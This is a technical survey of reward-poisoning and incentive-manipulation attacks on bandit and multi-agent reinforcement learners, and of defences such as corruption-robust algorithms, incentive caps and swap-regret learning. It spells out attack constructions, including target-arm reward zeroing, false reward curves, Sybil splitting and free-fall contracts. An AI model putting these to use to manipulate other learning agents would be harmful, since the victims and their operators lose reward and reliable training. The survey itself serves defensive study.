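Here t is the current round and N_i is the number of times the algorithm has pulled arm i. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times in the first t rounds, even if an attacker picks all the rewards, provided they lie between 0 and 1. An arm with fewer than log t pulls has a bonus of at least √8, or about 2.8, while an arm pulled very often can't score much above 1, so UCB pulls the neglected arm.

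The guarantee holds only once t is large enough, which for three arms means after about 36,000 rounds. After a million rounds, it ensures only 13 pulls per arm, where a floor of ε = 0.1 would give about 33,000. UCB loses far less reward to exploration but collects much less evidence about arms that look bad.

UCB's forced exploration protects a recipient only if something else limits the incentives that UCB counts as reward. If a sender pays 50 for pulling one arm, that arm scores at least 50, and the bonus of an arm that UCB has pulled once doesn't reach 50 until about round e^300.

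Rangi and colleagues showed that, when rewards are bounded, an attacker needs a corruption budget of order log T to make UCB's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A budget of lower order is spread over at least log(T/2) pulls of the best arm, so it shifts that arm's average too little to matter in the long run.

An attack budget of order log T is also enough, and not only against UCB. Rangi and colleagues' attacker picks a target arm, leaves its rewards alone, and changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls any other arm. This makes the target look like the best arm. Any algorithm whose regret is normally of order log T will then pull the other arms only about log T times, and the attacker has to act only on those pulls. With K arms and a target whose true average reward is μ, the expected corruption is of order (K − 1) · log T / μ². Constant exploration forces the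 attacker to use more corruption, because every exploratory pull must be spoiled, but it also makes the learner's regret proportional to T even without an attack.

A LIO sender can carry out this attack because it sees the recipient's action before it sends anything. A dishonest one can cancel the reward of the wrong actions with negative incentives. If the recipient discards negative incentives, the attacker must instead make the target action look better by sending a positive incentive each time the recipient chooses it. Incentives that total C raise an average over N pulls by only C/N, so against UCB the total the attacker must send grows with T instead of log T. The recipient loses nothing by discarding negative incentives when it deals with honest LIO senders, because they never send any. But neither growth rate will deter a sender with an unlimited budget. Rangi and colleagues' remedy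 is to let the learner pay for verified rewards.

### Algorithms built to withstand corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, began a line of algorithms that tolerate some tampering without knowing how much to expect. They had in mind problems such as click fraud, where most of the data is genuine and bots supply the rest. In each round, the learner settles on a probability for every arm, and nature draws a reward for each. The adversary sees the rewards and the probabilities and alters what it likes, and only then does the learner draw its arm. The corruption budget C adds up the largest change in each round:

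C = Σ_t max_a |altered reward of a − true reward of a|

Standard methods handle corrupted rewards badly because they rule out arms early. Active arm elimination, for example, pulls all the arms in turn and permanently drops one as soon as its average reward is clearly below another's. An adversary can therefore get the best arm dropped by corrupting only the first few rounds, on the order of log T.

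If the learner knows C, it can widen its margin of error by about C/n before it drops an arm, because corruption that totals C can move an average over n pulls by at most that much. If C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination algorithm, called layers, in parallel and choose at random which one handles each round. Because the choice is random, a layer that handles one round in a thousand receives on average a thousandth of the corruption. If C is 1,000, that layer has to tolerate only about 1. The rarely used layers learn slowly but are less affected by corruption, so when one of them drops an arm, the faster layers must drop it too.

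Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order K·C · Σ 1/Δ_i, where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δ_i is the gap between arm i's true average and the best arm's. Lykouris and colleagues proved that some growth with C is unavoidable: any algorithm with regret of order log T on clean data can suffer regret proportional to C on corrupted data. Bandit algorithms designed for fully adversarial rewards also withstand early tampering, but their regret is typically of order √T even without tampering.

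Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved the bound with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never drops an arm. It works in epochs whose length grows roughly fourfold each time:

1. At the start of an epoch, it takes the gap it estimated for each arm in the previous epoch.
2. It assigns each arm a number of pulls proportional to 1/gap², so arms that look bad get few pulls but always some.
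3. It draws arms at random in those proportions until the epoch ends.
4. It estimates the gaps afresh from this epoch's rewards alone, and sets any estimate below 2^−m to 2^−m, where m is the epoch's number.

Because the order is random, the adversary can't predict which round will sample a given arm, so it has to spread its corruption over the whole epoch to distort that arm's average. Corruption from earlier epochs affects later ones only through the number of pulls it caused the algorithm to assign, and in Gupta and colleagues' analysis its weight falls by a factor of eight with each later epoch.

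The regret is of order K·C + Σ 1/Δ_i, again leaving out logarithmic factors. Corruption now adds a term to the normal regret instead of multiplying it. On the hardest problems, regret with clean data is of order √(KT), so C can be as large as order √(T/K) without changing the order of the regret. With four arms and a million rounds, √(T/K) is 500.

These guarantees need a lot of data. BARBAR's proof sets the number of pulls per arm in the first epoch to 1024 · ln(8K·log₂T / δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With K = 3 arms, T = 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the first epoch alone takes about 32,500 rounds of uniformly random choices. For comparison, LIO solves ER(2,1) in at most 100,000 steps (20,000 episodes of at most five steps each). A tuned version of BARBAR would surely use smaller constants, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

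An attacker can also exploit the way BARBAR sets the length of each epoch. The length depends on the rewards observed in the previous epoch, so false rewards can lengthen it and add pulls of bad arms. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) introduces a variant, BARBAT, that fixes the lengths in advance and gives the spare pulls to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. This addresses a question Gupta and colleagues left open, whether a learner that doesn't know C can avoid the factor K in K·C. Other researchers have extended BARBAR to more kinds of bandit, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists a 2021 version for several agents that also keeps their communication efficient.

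### Why the order of moves matters

BARBAR's bound is compatible with Rangi and colleagues' attack because the two results rest on different assumptions about what the attacker sees. With a corruption budget of order log T, BARBAR's regret stays polylogarithmic, meaning that it grows no faster than some power of log T. The attack uses a polylogarithmic budget to force regret of order T on any such algorithm. Lykouris and Gupta assume that the attacker commits to its changes before the learner draws an arm. Rangi and colleagues let it wait for the draw, so it uses none of its budget on rounds in which the learner already does what the attacker wants.

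LIO senders also choose their incentives after the recipient draws its action, so the guarantees of the corruption-robust algorithms don't apply to LIO as it stands. Requiring each sender to publish a price list before the draw, with one incentive for every action the recipient might take, could restore the missing condition. Honest senders would lose little, since LIO's incentive function already maps actions to payments and they could evaluate it for each action in advance. An attacker that wanted to punish every action but one would have to list those punishments in every round. If the system charged senders for what they list instead of what they pay out, the attack would cost an amount proportional to T. Neither PIMbot paper considers such a rule, and it would need a trusted way to stop senders from revising their lists.

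The bandit results assume that each arm's true rewards follow a fixed distribution. These true rewards have to include honest incentives. Otherwise, an honest sender that gives an incentive of 2 in every round uses up a corruption budget of 2T over T rounds, which makes the bound vacuous. But honest senders change their incentives as they learn, so the true rewards don't follow a fixed distribution.

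Games with several steps make this harder. In 2021 Lykouris and three co-authors extended corruption-robust exploration to episodic reinforcement learning, where an adversary may alter both the rewards and the transitions between states. Their algorithms come close to the best possible regret on clean data and get gradually worse as total corruption grows. But for a recipient in the Escape Room, the other agents are part of the environment. Whether moving to the door ends the episode depends on who is at the lever, and that changes as the others learn. Measured against any fixed environment, even honest partners' behaviour may therefore count as corruption in almost every episode. The guarantee would fit better if the agents took turns to learn, with the others' policies and incentive functions frozen for thousands of episodes at a time. That would slow training, and a dishonest agent could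 keep changing its behaviour during the freeze.

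## Caps on the incentives an agent may receive

The bandit guarantees assume that every reward lies in a known range, but a LIO recipient adds up all the incentives it receives, however large. An inbound cap sets that range. The recipient applies the cap when it counts incentives as reward, so a sender can't evade it by altering its own network, as it can with LIO's R_max.

A per-step cap limits what the recipient counts at each step, a per-episode cap limits the total over one run of the task, and a lifetime cap limits the total over all of training. A low per-step cap can still allow a large total. In the Escape Room, a sender that keeps to 2 per step can send up to 200,000 over the 20,000 episodes that LIO takes to master ER(2,1).

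### Capping each sender or the total

If the cap applies to each sender separately, k senders acting together can deliver k times the cap. A single attacker can do the same by registering extra identities (a Sybil attack) and splitting one large incentive into many small ones that each stay under the cap. Signed messages don't prevent this, because each fake sender can sign its own. A per-sender cap therefore works only if somebody controls who may join the group.

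A cap on the total holds however many senders there are. The recipient counts

min(b, Σ_i max(0, r_i))

where r_i is the incentive from sender i and b is the cap. It discards negative incentives before adding, since a negative one could otherwise cancel an honest payment within the sum.

A cap on the total incentive lets an attacker crowd out honest senders. If the attacker sends the full cap b at every step, the recipient counts b whatever the honest senders do, so their incentives no longer favour one action over another. Without the cap, this constant incentive would cancel out of the expected update when episodes have a fixed length. A recipient that keeps separate estimates for each sender could subtract constants before applying the cap. It could also reserve an equal share of b for each sender, but then each honest sender's share would shrink as the group grows, and invented senders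 would also get shares.

An agent can also count only one of the incentives it receives instead of adding them up. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which an agent whose situation is not getting worse sends its neighbours a reward of fixed size, called a request, and each neighbour replies with a positive or negative reward. The recipient counts only the largest request, so ten senders have no more effect than one. The agent that sent the request counts only the lowest reply, which is riskier because one hostile neighbour can impose a penalty even if all the others reply positively. The protocol also assumes that all tokens have the agreed size. A recipient that doesn't check this would count an attacker's oversized request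 because it is the largest.

### Budgets for giving

Earlier work put the limit on the giver. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) compared three rules for agents that can choose to reward others. Under zero-sum gifting, an agent can give as often as it likes, but its own reward falls by the amount it gives. With a fixed budget, it can give up to B per episode without reducing its own reward. A replenishable budget starts each episode at zero and grows with the reward the agent collects from the environment, but not with gifts from other agents.

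The rules were tested in Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes others from the game for 25 steps. A gift of 1 is split equally among the agents in range. The fixed budget was 40, and the replenishable one grew by 1 for every two apples.

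Agents with either kind of budget over-harvested from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500, as did agents that couldn't give at all. Only the zero-sum agents avoided this slump, and they reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner. Lupu and Precup attribute much of this difference to a side effect of random exploration. It sometimes made the zero-sum agents give, which reduced their reward whenever another agent was in range, so they learned early to remove any agent in front of them. This later kept the number of harvesters at a level the apples could sustain. Lupu and Precup also think that gifts encouraged some restraint, but giving died out under all three rules.

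The advantage of zero-sum gifting hasn't appeared consistently across experiments. Kölle and colleagues tested both zero-sum gifting and a fixed budget of 10 gifts per 50-round episode in three repeated two-player games. Their learners used simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the zero-sum agents ended in mutual defection, while those with a budget had brief spells of cooperation. In Stag Hunt, the zero-sum agents never learned to hunt together, though Wang and colleagues had found that zero-sum gifts made joint hunting more likely for ordinary deep Q-learning agents.

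None of these experiments included a dishonest agent, but the rules would constrain one differently. Under zero-sum gifting, an agent that sends a constant incentive of 50 loses 50 reward per step for each recipient. This should deter an attacker that wants private gain, but it won't deter one that ignores its own losses to make the team fail. A fixed budget limits both kinds of attacker. With a replenishable budget, a saboteur who stalls the team soon has nothing left to send. In the Escape Room, however, environment reward arrives only as the episode ends, so a budget that starts each episode at zero could never supply the incentive to pull the lever. It would have to carry over between episodes.

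When the limit applies to giving, the amount one agent can receive also grows with the size of the group. With a budget of 40 each, the other nine Harvest agents could send one agent 360 in an episode, about three times the highest average returns in the experiment. Someone other than the sender must also enforce the limit. In Lupu and Precup's design, the environment can enforce it because it carries out the gifts and can refuse them, whereas the attacker in *PIMbot* enforces its own budget.

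### The margin that a cap protects

Let V(π) be the honest return of policy π, meaning the expected sum of environment reward and honest incentives over an episode while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. Suppose that manipulation adds between 0 and b to what the recipient counts at each step, and that an episode lasts at most H steps. The return the recipient experiences, W(π), then satisfies

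V(π) ≤ W(π) ≤ V(π) + bH

Now take two policies, A and B, whose honest returns differ by more than bH, with A the better. Then

W(A) ≥ V(A) > V(B) + bH ≥ W(B)

so A still looks better, however the attacker times its payments. The same inequalities limit the damage when the attack does succeed. If M is the policy with the highest W and A the one with the highest V, then

V(M) ≥ W(M) − bH ≥ W(A) − bH ≥ V(A) − bH

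and a recipient that learns the best policy for the manipulated rewards gives up at most bH of honest return.

A cap of b on the total meets the condition as long as the honest senders' incentives alone total no more than b. An attacker can then raise the counted total as far as b but can't lower it. If the recipient also accepts negative incentives down to −b, the margin doubles to 2bH, because the attacker can make A look worse while making B look better.

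With discounting, the number of steps H becomes

(1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)

With LIO's γ of 0.99, this multiplier is 4.90 in a five-step Escape Room episode, 39.5 in a 50-step Cleanup episode, and 100 in a task that never ends. A small per-step cap can therefore still allow a large margin in a long task. A per-episode cap of B avoids the multiplication, so the margin is B.

The bound can't be improved in general, because an attacker that can tell the two policies apart from their first actions can give the agent an incentive of b at every step of B and none for A, which uses the whole margin.

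It leaves two things out. It holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, but an attacker can also change the honest returns, for instance by keeping others away from the lever. It also compares expected returns, which are a poor guide to how long a learner needs to find the better policy. A cap also helps with learning time, by limiting the noise in the updates. In the one-step game with rewards of 1 and 0, adding a constant of 2 gives updates of +1.5 and −1, or five times the original noise, whereas adding 50 gives about a hundred times.

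### Two roles in the Escape Room

In ER(3,1), one agent at the lever is enough. An honest payer offers 2 for the pull, and an attacker sends c per step to each of the others for as long as the game lasts. The thresholds are those already worked out for a constant incentive. Without discounting, stalling beats leaving by the door only if c exceeds 2.5, but it beats an honestly paid pull once c exceeds 0.25.

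LIO's own limit of 2 would fall between these thresholds if recipients enforced it on each sender. It would protect the agent heading for the door, which would get 12 for leaving and 10 for stalling. The agent at the lever would still get more for standing still (10) than for pulling (3). If a second attacker sent another 2, the agent heading for the door would also get more for stalling (20) than for leaving (14).

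These thresholds assume that the attacker pays for everything. If it pays only for standing still, they fall to 2 at the door and 0.2 at the lever. These values match the margin bound exactly, since 5 × 2 is the 10 at stake at the door and 5 × 0.2 is the 1 that an honestly paid pull is worth. A cap of 2 on the total payment also lowers the lever's threshold to 0.2, even when the attacker pays for everything. The honest payment for a pull already reaches the cap, so anything the attacker adds to it doesn't count, but its payments for standing still count in full.

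Lowering the per-step cap wouldn't protect the agent at the lever. The honest payer rewards a pull once, but the attacker can reward waiting five times. If each can send up to b per step, pulling brings at most 2b − 1 and waiting brings 5b, which is larger for any b.

A per-episode cap removes this advantage. Suppose the honest payer still gives 2 for a pull and the attacker spreads its allowance evenly over the five steps:

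| Limit on the attacker | Pull the lever | Leave by the door | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 per step) | 51 | 60 | 250 |
| 2 per step | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 per episode | 1.4 | 10.4 | 2 |
| 1 per episode | 1.2 | 10.2 | 1 |

When the attacker can spend at most 2 per episode, the door is safe by a wide margin, and stalling beats pulling by 0.6 instead of 7. Pulling beats stalling once the attacker has less than 1.25 per episode. But in the last row the attacker has a lower limit than the honest payer, and a recipient that could tell them apart wouldn't need a cap. If both had a limit of 1, the honest payment would only cover the cost of the pull, so pulling would yield 0.2 and waiting would yield 1.

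Under equal limits, the number of senders on each side decides the outcome. Suppose m honest senders each pay their full allowance B for a pull, and k attackers each pay theirs for standing still. Pulling wins if

(m − k) · B > 1

Two honest payers can outbid one attacker when B exceeds 1, but a single honest payer can't at any B. Several agents may have reason to pay, since everyone at the open door collects 10. However, this defense depends on the number of senders, so it again requires keeping fake senders out.

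The right allowance also depends on the task. In Cleanup, an agent may deserve a reward for each useful shot of its cleaning beam, and a LIO partner can give it a total reward of up to 100 over 50 steps. A cap of 2 per episode would stop these rewards after the first shot or two.

### Payments that fade as learning settles

Even a lifetime cap may not stop an attacker, because the total incentive needed can be small. A corruption budget of order log T is enough to mislead many bandit algorithms over T rounds. Groups of learners can be misled with a small total for a similar reason: once they have settled where the attacker wants them, the attacker needs to add almost no further incentives.

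*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) studies an outside designer who changes the payoffs of a repeated game to make the players settle on a chosen combination of actions. The players are no-regret learners, meaning their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, and each sees only its own payoff. The designer leaves the payoffs of the target combination unchanged and alters the others so that, whatever the other players do, each player does better by at least a fixed margin when it plays its part in the target. Every departure from the target then adds at least that margin to the player's regret. If regret is of order √T, there can be only about √T departures, and the designer alters the payoffs players receive only in those rounds.

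In one experiment the target was mutual silence in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The designer penalised a player who betrayed a silent partner and compensated the partner. Averaged over five trials, the results were:

| Rounds played | Rounds on target | Cost per round | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 0.71 | 7,100 |
| 100,000 | 94% | 0.28 | 28,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.09 | 90,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 99% | 0.03 | 300,000 |

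The total keeps rising, by a factor of three or four for each tenfold increase in rounds, but the cost per round almost vanishes.

Ma and colleagues also made one player of rock-paper-scissors choose rock while the other chose paper, so that the first lost nearly every time. The target payoffs were already at the ends of the game's range, which left no room to make the alternatives worse for the loser. The designer therefore had to alter the target payoffs too, by an amount that faded over time. This requires larger changes in total, of order T^(3/4) at best over T rounds for the learning algorithm they used. After ten million rounds, the players made the intended choices 88% of the time, with payoff changes averaging 0.40 per round. A check on the size of rewards would not detect a second version, which reported only ordinary wins and losses, drawn at random with the right average. It also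 reached 88%, with changes averaging 0.41 per round.

This designer is stronger than a dishonest LIO agent because it knows the original game and can raise or lower every player's payoff, but an attacker may not need that much power.

### Poisoning a single agent

*Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that tamper with only one agent's rewards. Its proofs cover strongly monotone games, which have continuous actions and exactly one Nash equilibrium, which known algorithms find. An example is Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

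The attack works on the victim's reward curve, the reward it gets for each action given what the others do:

1. The attacker slides the curve sideways by δ, so that its peak sits over the wrong action.
2. It moves the curve down until the false peak touches the true curve.
3. In each round it changes the victim's observed reward from the true value to the one on the false curve.

The two values are equal at the false peak, so the change needed shrinks towards zero as the victim's choices approach it. The other agents receive true rewards throughout, but they adapt to the victim's new behaviour, which shifts the whole equilibrium.

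How much this costs depends on how fast the learners converge. Let a be the convergence rate, defined so that the expected p-th power of their distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as t^(−pa). Yao and colleagues proved that the total cost is at most of order

T^(1 − pa/(p+1))

With p = 2, an older algorithm called MAMD has a = 1/6, which gives an exponent of 8/9. The faster MD-SCB has a = 1/4, which gives an exponent of 5/6. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the total incentives needed to mislead the learners are about 215,000 for MAMD and 100,000 for MD-SCB. Misleading the faster learners takes less because they settle on the false equilibrium sooner.

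Yao and colleagues ran the attack on Cournot games with 10, 50 and 100 firms, repeating each simulation 20 times. Poisoning one firm moved the group to a different resting point in every case. For both algorithms, MD-SCB and MAMD, settings that converged faster needed a smaller total change. The shift was smaller in larger groups with MD-SCB but showed no clear pattern with MAMD.

One of their settings can be solved by hand. Ten identical firms would normally produce 16.4 units each. The attack makes firm 1's best output look 10 units higher than it is. Solving the firms' best-response equations gives a new equilibrium in which firm 1 produces 34.5 units and the others 14.5 each. Total profit falls from 134 to 120, in line with the lower welfare that Yao and colleagues observed. But firm 1's true profit rises from 13.4 to 25.1, because the other firms produce less. A poisoned agent can therefore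 earn more than before, in which case its earnings would not reveal the attack.

### Slower learning tolerates more

The link between speed and vulnerability also suggests a defence. Yao and colleagues let the learning rate of MD-SCB shrink as t^(−φ), where the standard choice is φ = 1/2. If the total corruption up to any round t is at most of order t^ρ, with ρ below 1, they proved that setting

φ = (2/3) · (ρ + 1/2)

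makes the learners converge to the true equilibrium anyway. Their expected squared distance from it then falls as T^(−2(1−ρ)/3).

Convergence can be very slow. For ρ = 5/6, the order of corruption that suffices for an attack on the standard version, φ is 8/9 and the squared distance falls as T^(−1/9). Reducing the squared distance to a tenth of its value then takes a billion times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many for the standard version without an attack.

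Yao and colleagues also give lower and upper limits on the corruption that any learner with a given rate a can withstand. A version of MD-SCB with that rate still finds the true equilibrium under any corruption of order T^ρ with ρ below 1 − a, while their attack needs an exponent of at most 1 − 2a/3. What happens between these two limits is unknown. They are 0.75 and 0.83 at the fastest possible rate, a = 1/4, and 0.95 and 0.97 at a = 0.05.

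The designer needs an upper limit on the total corruption to choose φ, and a lifetime cap on incentives could supply one. If a recipient counts at most t^ρ in incentives up to round t, the designer knows the worst case in advance and can slow the learning accordingly. The theorem wouldn't apply directly to LIO, because LIO's agents choose among a few discrete actions and its games can have several equilibria.

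### When payments can only add

The single-agent attack relies on lowering rewards, because the attacker has to hide how good the victim's true best action is if the victim tries it. The game designer in the Prisoner's Dilemma likewise has to penalise betrayal. If the recipient discards negative incentives, neither can lower rewards, and the attack cost grows at a different rate.

Suppose a learner's best honest alternative earns g more per round than the action the attacker wants. The attacker can't make the alternative look worse, so it has to pay about g in every round, or about gT in total. Otherwise the learner's regret will grow in proportion to T. In the Cournot example, g is 0.05 × 10² = 5, so the attacker would have to pay 5 per round for as long as it wanted to keep firm 1 at the chosen action. A lifetime cap that grows more slowly than T would eventually stop the attack.

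The argument fails if the attacker's target is already an equilibrium, because g is then zero or less. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) examines how little a mediator can pay to move players from one equilibrium to another when payments can't be negative. In games with simultaneous moves and rewards between 0 and 1, the mediator gives each player that plays its part in the target a small bonus, plus 1 as compensation if any other player departs from the target. No single payment exceeds 2. Each player's best choice is then to follow the target whatever the others do, and once everyone does, the mediator pays only the bonuses. By setting a smaller bonus for longer games, the mediator can reduce the average payment to order T^(−1/4) for learners with regret of order √T. The total is then of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million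 rounds, ignoring constants.

Zhang and colleagues aim for good equilibria, but their method works for any equilibrium in which no player randomises. In Stag Hunt, an attacker could use it to move a group from hunting stag together to hunting hares. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the attacker might only have to wait, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. An honest sender must keep paying more than 1 per round to sustain it, and a lifetime cap would eventually end those payments.

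Per-round caps can also hinder well-meant steering. In games with several moves, a mediator may see only the moves that players actually make, as a LIO sender does. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under this restriction, for any fixed per-round limit there is a game in which no mediator can reliably bring the players to the equilibrium with the highest total reward. Their example is an n-player Stag Hunt. To encourage hunting without also paying those who already hunt together, the mediator must offer a payment at a point that play seldom reaches, and that payment must exceed n/2 to have any effect. Steering becomes possible again if the limit may grow in proportion to T^(1/8).

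The case for a fixed limit on total payments rests on a firmer result. Zhang and colleagues showed that in a simple coordination game, no fixed budget, however large, can guarantee steering if play goes on long enough. Their proof constructs players that keep to the old equilibrium whenever it remains one under the payments on offer, and otherwise choose actions that cost the mediator more than 1/2. A budget of B therefore runs out after at most 2B such rounds, and the players' regret stays within the allowed √T.

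Not every learner would resist in this way. The players in the proof respond to each round's offers, whereas a policy-gradient learner changes gradually and may stop exploring, like the LIO partner that kept pulling the lever at a loss. An attacker with a fixed lifetime allowance could spend it early and rely on the learner to continue the same behavior unpaid. A lifetime cap therefore needs to be combined with an exploration floor so that the recipient can notice that the payments have stopped.

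## Refusing incentives and learning rules that limit exploitation

Caps limit how much incentive a sender can give, but a sender can also exploit a recipient by withdrawing incentives. It rewards the recipient honestly until the recipient has learned the behaviour the sender wants, then stops. Caps don't prevent this, because no single reward is larger than an honest one. A LIO sender may do this without any dishonest intent, as happened in the one-sided Escape Room to the agent that kept pulling the lever at a loss.

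### Measuring exploitation

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a measure of this kind of loss:

e = max(0, G_independent − G_incentives)

G_incentives is the agent's return when the agents learn from each other's incentives, including the incentives themselves. G_independent is its return in a separate training run where all agents learn from environment reward alone. A positive e means the agent would have done better if it had never taken part in the exchange.

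The result depends on how well the independent learners do, and in the standard ER(2,1) they do badly. Each has occasionally found the door open and collected 10, so both go to the door and end up with −1. A recipient stuck at the lever for −1 would then have an exploitation of zero, even though it could have earned 0 by standing still. Chelărescu therefore cut the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1, and in this version independent learners stay at the start and earn 0.

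Two LIO agents cooperated in the modified game, but one took the whole reward at the door. The other kept going to the lever after the incentives had stopped, and its return was negative.

### An action for rejecting incentives

Chelărescu then let each agent decide, alongside its ordinary move, whether to reject the incentives it was receiving. A rejected incentive still reduced the sender's reward. Chelărescu hoped senders would learn to offer at least as much as the recipient loses by cooperating. Instead, both agents learned to stay at the start and earned 0, so rejection ended cooperation as well as exploitation.

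The choice of game may have made this outcome likely. The door is worth 1.1 and pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1, so cooperation leaves the two agents only 0.1 to share, and an incentive benefits both only if it is between 1 and 1.1. In the original game, any incentive between 1 and 10 would benefit both. Rejection might do less harm there, but the thesis doesn't test this. Early in training, the recipient also rejects about half of the incentives it is offered, because it hasn't learned which to accept. LIO's largest incentive in the Escape Room is 2, so random rejection reduces its average value to 1, which only offsets the penalty for pulling the lever.

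The reject action also seems poorly matched to the problem. Honest LIO incentives are never negative, so an ordinary learner can't raise its immediate reward by rejecting one. When the sender withdraws its payments, there is nothing left to reject, and the recipient then needs to leave the lever, which it could always do. Chelărescu suggests that recipients could learn when to reject the way LIO senders learn what to pay, by working out how accepting an incentive will change their own later behaviour. This would at least give them a reason to reject a payment that would lead to a bad outcome, but nobody has tried it on this problem.

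In Cleanup, the sender lost. Chelărescu trained two ordinary LIO agents, and the one picking apples ended with −60 while the one cleaning the river ended with +100. Independent learners earned +5 each. The apple picker gave its partner more reward for cleaning than its apples were worth, and whenever it tried to give less, its partner stopped cleaning. By Chelărescu's measure, the apple picker's exploitation was 65. Yet the pair earned 40 together instead of 10, and because transfers between the agents cancel out of the sum, the result looks like a success if judged only by the joint score. Letting recipients refuse incentives would not have protected the apple picker, because it was the one sending them.

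For each setting, the thesis shows one learning curve per agent and does not state how many runs or random seeds each curve represents, so the results can't show how often rejection destroys cooperation.

### A contract that drops to zero

Economic theory treats withdrawal more precisely. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, studied a sender that pays a recipient for results over many rounds and knows that the recipient is a learning algorithm. In one of their examples the recipient has three levels of effort:

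| Effort | Cost to the recipient | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

A success is worth 1 to the sender, which pays the recipient a share α of it. Moderate effort becomes worthwhile for the recipient at α = 1/3 and high effort at α = 2/3. These two values are the best choices for a sender that never changes α. At 1/3, the recipient succeeds half the time and the sender keeps two thirds of each success. At 2/3, the recipient always succeeds and the sender keeps one third. Either way, the sender earns an average of 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

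Suppose instead that the sender pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. The totals below show what each level of effort would have earned the recipient if it had used that level from the start:

| | None | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 600 rounds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After 900 rounds | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| After 1,200 rounds | 0 | 0 | −200 |

A recipient that always picks the action with the best total so far works hard for 600 rounds. It then drops to moderate effort for another 600 rounds without pay, because the total for moderate effort takes that long to fall to zero. The sender earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, for a total of 500 instead of 400. The recipient earns 100 and then loses all of it.

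Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They proved that when the result is either success or failure, no other sequence of contracts earns the sender more against this type of recipient, a *mean-based* learner, which rarely picks an action whose total reward is well behind the best total. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of each action according to its past rewards, and EXP3, its counterpart for learners that see only the reward of the action they took. LIO's policy-gradient learners aren't strictly mean-based, because they keep no totals for the actions they didn't take, but they too are slow to return to an action they have almost abandoned.

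The sender has to know when the game will end. If the example ran for 2,400 rounds, the recipient would stop working around round 1,200, and the sender, if it made no further payments, would finish with 500 instead of the 800 from a fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that uncertainty about the end sharply reduces the advantage a sender can guarantee itself. Keeping the length of training secret is an easy defence, but it works only while the recipient is still learning. If the recipient's training stops during the free fall, its policy is frozen and it will keep working unpaid.

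A sender may also not know the recipient's costs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that even with only two possible sets of payoffs, no single strategy guarantees the sender the value of the best fixed contract against every no-regret learner. Secrecy is still not a safe defence because, according to *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025), a sender can eventually extract the entire surplus from any agent with private information whose learning rule guarantees only low ordinary regret.

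### Why low regret is not enough

The recipient in the free-fall example has zero regret even though it worked unpaid for half the game, because it earned 0 in total and the best fixed action would also have earned 0. Chelărescu's measure would also be 0, because without incentives the recipient would have made no effort and earned nothing.

*Swap regret* does. It takes all the rounds in which the learner chose a given action and asks how much more it would have earned by choosing some other action in exactly those rounds. It does this for every action and adds up the gains:

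SR_n = max_φ Σ_t (X_{t,φ(I_t)} − X_{t,I_t})

As in the definition of ordinary regret, I_t is the action chosen in round t and X_{t,i} is the reward of action i. The rule φ assigns a replacement to each action. Ordinary regret is the special case in which φ assigns the same replacement to every action.

In the example, the recipient lost 100 over the 600 rounds of moderate effort and would have lost nothing by idling in those rounds. Replacing high effort with another action would not have done noticeably better. The recipient's swap regret is therefore 100, a twelfth of the number of rounds, and it would remain a twelfth in a longer game. A learner is said to have no swap regret if its swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

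The standard way to build such a learner comes from Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. It runs a separate no-regret learner for each action:

1. The learner attached to action a proposes probabilities for what to play in place of a.
2. The algorithm looks for overall probabilities p that stay the same if every action is replaced as its own learner proposes.
3. It draws an action from p.
4. It passes the round's rewards to all the learners, scaled down for each by the probability p gave to its action.

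The learner attached to moderate effort therefore learns mostly from rounds in which moderate effort was likely. In the free-fall example, these are the unpaid rounds, so the learner soon proposes doing nothing. The survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that a learner with no swap regret starts gathering fresh data when it changes its action, while a mean-based learner relies on outdated totals.

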